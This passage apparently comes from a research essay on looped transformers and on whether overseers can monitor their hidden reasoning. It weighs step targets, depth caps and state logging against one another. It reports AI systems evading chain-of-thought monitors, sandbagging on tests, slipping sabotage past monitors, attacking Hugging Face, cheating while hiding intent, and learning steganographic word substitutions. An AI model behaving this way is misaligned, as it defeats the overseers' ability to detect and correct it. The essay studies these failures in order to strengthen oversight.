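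Kahn collected more specific objections. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to an incident in July in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. Several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

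Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, didn't deny that Astra loops, but replied that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Hashim takes this to mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning, since GPT-4 couldn't do much in a single step.

Pachocki's reply assumes that effective depth matters more than looping. A 32-layer model that loops twice and an ordinary 64-layer model both apply 64 layers before writing a token, so the longest chain of hidden steps should be similar in both. The looped model may even be easier to interpret. In Sesodia and colleagues' ring experiments, the nodes of a walk became decodable over successive loops, but in one ordinary transformer they all appeared within a few late layers. However, models with the same effective depth can differ in ability. Kohli and colleagues' looped model learned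 to combine memorised facts, while an ordinary model of the same effective depth did not.

Depth is also easier to change in a looped model, because the number of loops is a setting, whereas an ordinary model's depth is fixed before training. A company could release a model with few loops and raise the number when a competitor pulls ahead. How well this would work depends on the model, since Ouro got worse when it ran six loops instead of four, but the small puzzle network of Li and colleagues kept improving on Sudoku beyond 20,000 effective steps. Pachocki's figure therefore describes Astra as it was in September and does not limit later versions.

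OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests showing that Astra is harder to monitor than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whatever the cause. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 percent on this kind of control, up from 16.1 percent for Sol. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that Astra can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

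*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on these results, adds that Astra can do much more than Sol without any chain of thought. Looping could produce this effect, but so could other improvements. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributes the decline in monitorability to greater intelligence rather than architecture. Comparing Astra with Sol can't settle whether he is right, because the two models differ in many other ways.

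The system card also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks for OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flagging system relies partly on the chain of thought, however, some of that drop could come from worse detection. OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit, but Gizmodo notes that the company doesn't define the limit. OpenAI also concludes that researchers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought, and step targets are one candidate.

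### Inkling 2 Mini and its research version

More is public about the design of Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, the model has 24 layers. The first six and last six run once, and the middle twelve run three times, for an effective depth of 6 + 3 × 12 + 6 = 48.

Looping is used to save computation at run time. A version without loops was 7.5 percent cheaper to train but needed 140 percent more computation at run time to match the looped one. A looped model doesn't always write less than its competitors. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) compares it with Qwen3.8 27B, a non-looped model with the same overall score. Inkling used about 38 percent more output tokens but about 2.8 times less computation.

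Thinking Machines also released a research model that can run different numbers of loops, and used it to study monitoring. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the model's time horizon without written reasoning rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three.

A model's time horizon measures how hard a problem it can solve by how long that problem takes a person. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the average time a person needs with a calculator, pen and paper, and finds the level at which a model succeeds half the time. On such a scale, the research model with three passes solves about half of the questions that take a person 37 seconds. Its time horizon grew by a factor of 2.3, while its effective depth doubled from 24 to 48 if it has the same layers as Inkling.

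On a test of serial reasoning, the research model kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it had in training. This is direct evidence that a developer can gain from raising the loop count after training, at least on some tasks. More loops also helped on tasks with very long inputs but not on tests of factual knowledge.

With more loops, the chain of thought became shorter but stayed legible, and the model didn't score higher on tests of sabotage. Both results are reassuring for a model of this size. But legibility applies only to the text the model still writes, and the shortening suggests that some reasoning moved into the loops, where a monitor that reads the text can't find it. A small model may also be too weak at sabotage for a few extra loops to make a measurable difference, so the sabotage result may not hold for a model like Astra.

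### What an overseer would gain

The two-part safety case proposed in Schulz (2025) is a useful standard for judging step targets. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Developers would first show that the model has no dangerous capabilities when it can't write a chain of thought, and then that a monitor can detect any dangerous capability that does depend on writing one.

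Looping makes the first part harder to show because it lets a model do more without writing. Step targets might compensate by making the additional reasoning readable, so that a monitor could follow the loops as well as the text. This only works if someone can supply the targets.

### Labels for the tasks that matter

A program can generate step targets for the relay, and could also do so for GraphWalks BFS, a network-search benchmark on which Thinking Machines' research model improved with more loops. But overseers are most concerned about open-ended work, such as writing code with access to a company's servers. Nobody can say what the state should contain after the second loop of the 40,000th token of such a task. Misbehaviour is even harder to label, because it has no reference solution and developers are unlikely to want to train a model on correct steps for planning sabotage.

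Supporters could answer that the labels only need to teach a habit, and that a model that learned to take one readable step per loop on puzzles and calculations might keep doing so on other tasks. Shapiro's converted Qwen model gives this some support. Its steps persisted after the targets were removed, and training on symbols helped it with sentences. But training on a second rule badly damaged what had been learned of the first, so the habit may not last through the varied training of a commercial model.

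Developers could also have another language model judge the decoded steps, as LSRL does for Huginn, but the judge may reward plausible text that has little to do with the computation. Getting labels is therefore a serious obstacle for general-purpose models, but much less of one for a narrow system that follows a known procedure.

### Room for steps in three loops

Inkling loops three times, which leaves two intermediate states for each token. With one step per loop, these could hold Max and Eve in a three-pass relay, but a longer relay wouldn't fit. Each loop also covers twelve layers. In the ring experiments, models with only eight layers per loop made several hops in a single loop, so a target of one simple step per loop might use only a fraction of Inkling's capacity.

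The number of states also makes them hard to interpret together. Inkling writes about 152,000 tokens per task in Artificial Analysis' tests, which means roughly 300,000 intermediate states. A plan that mattered to an overseer would usually span many tokens, and targets for individual tokens wouldn't show how their states relate to each other.

Arguably, a model with only two intermediate steps per token can do little hidden reasoning, and a longer plan would have to pass through the text. This is a good argument for keeping the number of loops low, but it also means that step targets add little. They would be more informative in a model with ten loops and nine intermediate states per token, but critics of looping most want companies to avoid that kind of model.

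### Whether the readable steps are the real ones

A model can meet every target while keeping the real answer in a part of the state that the reader ignores, so an overseer would need causal tests such as selective swaps. Such tests succeeded in the small models of Zhou and colleagues, where later loops clearly computed their results from a copied intermediate state. This shows that a looped model can work through its steps in order.

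Successful swaps on a thousand ordinary questions don't guarantee that the steps are real on the next one. Overseers need a monitor for the rare case in which a model pursues a different goal, and the readable steps may be least reliable then. One way to measure this risk is to train small models to display correct steps while using a hidden answer, then check how often auditors can identify them without being told which models are which. A high detection rate would make step targets much more credible.

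### The price of legible loops

The extra computation needed to read the loops seems manageable. If Inkling's last six layers served as the reader after the first and second passes, they would add 12 layer applications per token to the usual 48, a 25% increase, plus the computation for the output head. The version without loops needed 2.4 times as much computation to match Inkling, so most of the saving would remain.

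The effect on performance could be much larger. Step targets can rule out faster parallel methods such as repeated squaring. In the antonym experiment with Ouro, the model trained with step targets adapted far worse to longer problems than the one trained only on final answers. But on school mathematics, grading the steps of LOTUS during the loops made little difference to its accuracy.

A company might accept such a loss for tasks where mistakes are dangerous. But the recurrent block uses the same weights for every task, so the loss might affect other tasks too. The company would also have to compare step targets with running fewer loops. If making the steps legible removed most of the benefit of looping, a model with fewer loops would be safer and wouldn't require labels.

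### Training against a monitor

The last premise is that a reader remains trustworthy after being used in training. Experiments on chains of thought give reasons to doubt this. OpenAI found in 2025 that reading the chain of thought helped it catch misbehaviour during training, as Hashim notes. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) then made the monitor part of the training reward, using a second language model to read a coding agent's reasoning and lower the reward when it found signs of cheating.

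A small amount of this training produced a more capable agent that cheated less. With too much of it, the agent still cheated at a significant rate but hid its intentions from the monitor. Baker and colleagues recommend avoiding strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if this means giving up some performance, a loss they call a monitorability tax.

Penalties on particular words can have a similar effect. In *Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought Under Process Supervision*, Skaf and colleagues (2025) penalised models for using certain strings in their reasoning. The models replaced the strings with others and kept solving the task by the same method. They also replaced related strings that had never appeared in training.

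Even a loss that isn't applied to the chain of thought can affect it. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce outputs that looked safe to a monitor that couldn't read the reasoning. The reasoning could come to look safer too, partly because the same weights produce both. A further concern from the 2026 results for Astra is that the model may shorten its chain of thought disproportionately when a monitor is present, according to Gizmodo's account of the system card.

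Step targets create a different and in one respect milder pressure, because they reward correct intermediate results and don't punish signs of bad intent. If computing Max, then Eve, then Kai is also the easiest way to get the answer, training doesn't push the model to conceal anything. The danger is that when another method works better, the model can lower its loss by displaying the expected names while using that method.

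The pressure is stronger in another respect. The coding agent received only a score based on the monitor's verdict, whereas a step-target loss sends gradients through the reader itself, so every update adjusts the weights in a direction that improves the reader's output. The loss also trains the model to put prescribed content in the channel that a supervisor reads. OpenAI worries that Astra has become better at controlling what its monitored text contains, and step targets could teach a similar skill for iteration states.

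Developers can reduce the risk by using different readers for training and monitoring. They could train the loops through the output head, then fit a separate probe whose results never influence training. If the output head shows Eve while the probe finds Kai, the disagreement is a reason to investigate. The probe isn't fully independent, because training shaped the states it reads, but the loss didn't directly optimise its output. Developers should treat a score on the training reader as a measure of training success, not as evidence that the model is safe.

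### Four alternatives

Other methods avoid some of these problems.

| Method | Needs step labels | What the overseer gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step targets | Yes | An assigned result for each loop | The displayed steps may not be the ones the model uses |
| A cap on depth | No | Less hidden reasoning | The developer can raise the cap later |
| Reasoning kept in text | No | More of the reasoning in words | Writing costs time and money |
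| Logs of decoded states | No | A provisional prediction after each loop | Predictions rarely explain themselves |
| Variable loop counts in training | No | Provisional predictions that are easier to decode | Extra loops may become easier to add |

A cap on depth fits the first part of Schulz's safety case best, because it limits what the model can do without writing. The cap should apply to effective depth, since a limit of three loops restricts little if each loop can have a hundred layers. Developers could choose the cap by measuring the time horizon at several loop counts, as Thinking Machines did, and stopping before the model can do anything dangerous without text. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 suggests an informal cap, but outsiders would need a stated number and a way to verify it. With a cap, developers would give up whatever the additional loops would have contributed.

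Developers can also train a model to do more of its reasoning in text. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* describes a model that can stop computing at intermediate layers when the next token is easy to predict. Training then pressures it to stop early, so that longer reasoning has to appear in the chain of thought. Because training grades the amount of computation and not the content of the text, the model has less incentive to write misleading steps. The method doesn't solve the problem Astra presents, since a model with good control over its text can still leave out what matters. It also works against the main commercial reason for looping, which is to get more reasoning from each token.

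Logging is easier to try. A developer decodes the state after every loop, saves the result, and gives it to a monitor along with the chain of thought, but never uses it in training. *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a short research project on Huginn, found that the decoded states were sometimes interpretable and could show the model refining a wrong answer.

Such a log could focus on tokens whose prediction changed between loops. In most of the models that Olszowiec and colleagues tested, 11 to 24 percent of answer tokens changed after loop 1. At the same rate, Inkling would produce roughly 17,000 to 36,000 such tokens in an average task. An automated monitor could process that many, although a change may only be a different choice of words. The log doesn't show why a prediction changed, and it may miss reasoning that never appears as a next-token prediction.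 It also loses its main advantage if developers select training examples by how good the logs look.

Variable loop counts make these logs more useful because the final layers are trained to decode every state, as Huginn's coda was. In a model that always runs three loops, the final layers aren't trained to decode the states after loops 1 and 2, so the logs may be noisier. But stopping after a random number of loops also rewards a model for settling on its final answer early, so the decoded predictions are early answers and not necessarily steps.

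Variable loop counts also help researchers measure how hidden reasoning grows with depth, by comparing different loop counts in the same model. But this flexibility makes oversight harder. Thinking Machines' research model improved when it ran more loops than it had in training, so a developer who chose this method for its readable states would also have a model whose hidden reasoning was easy to extend. A cap on depth would then need to cover every later release, and the developer would have to repeat the safety tests before raising the cap.
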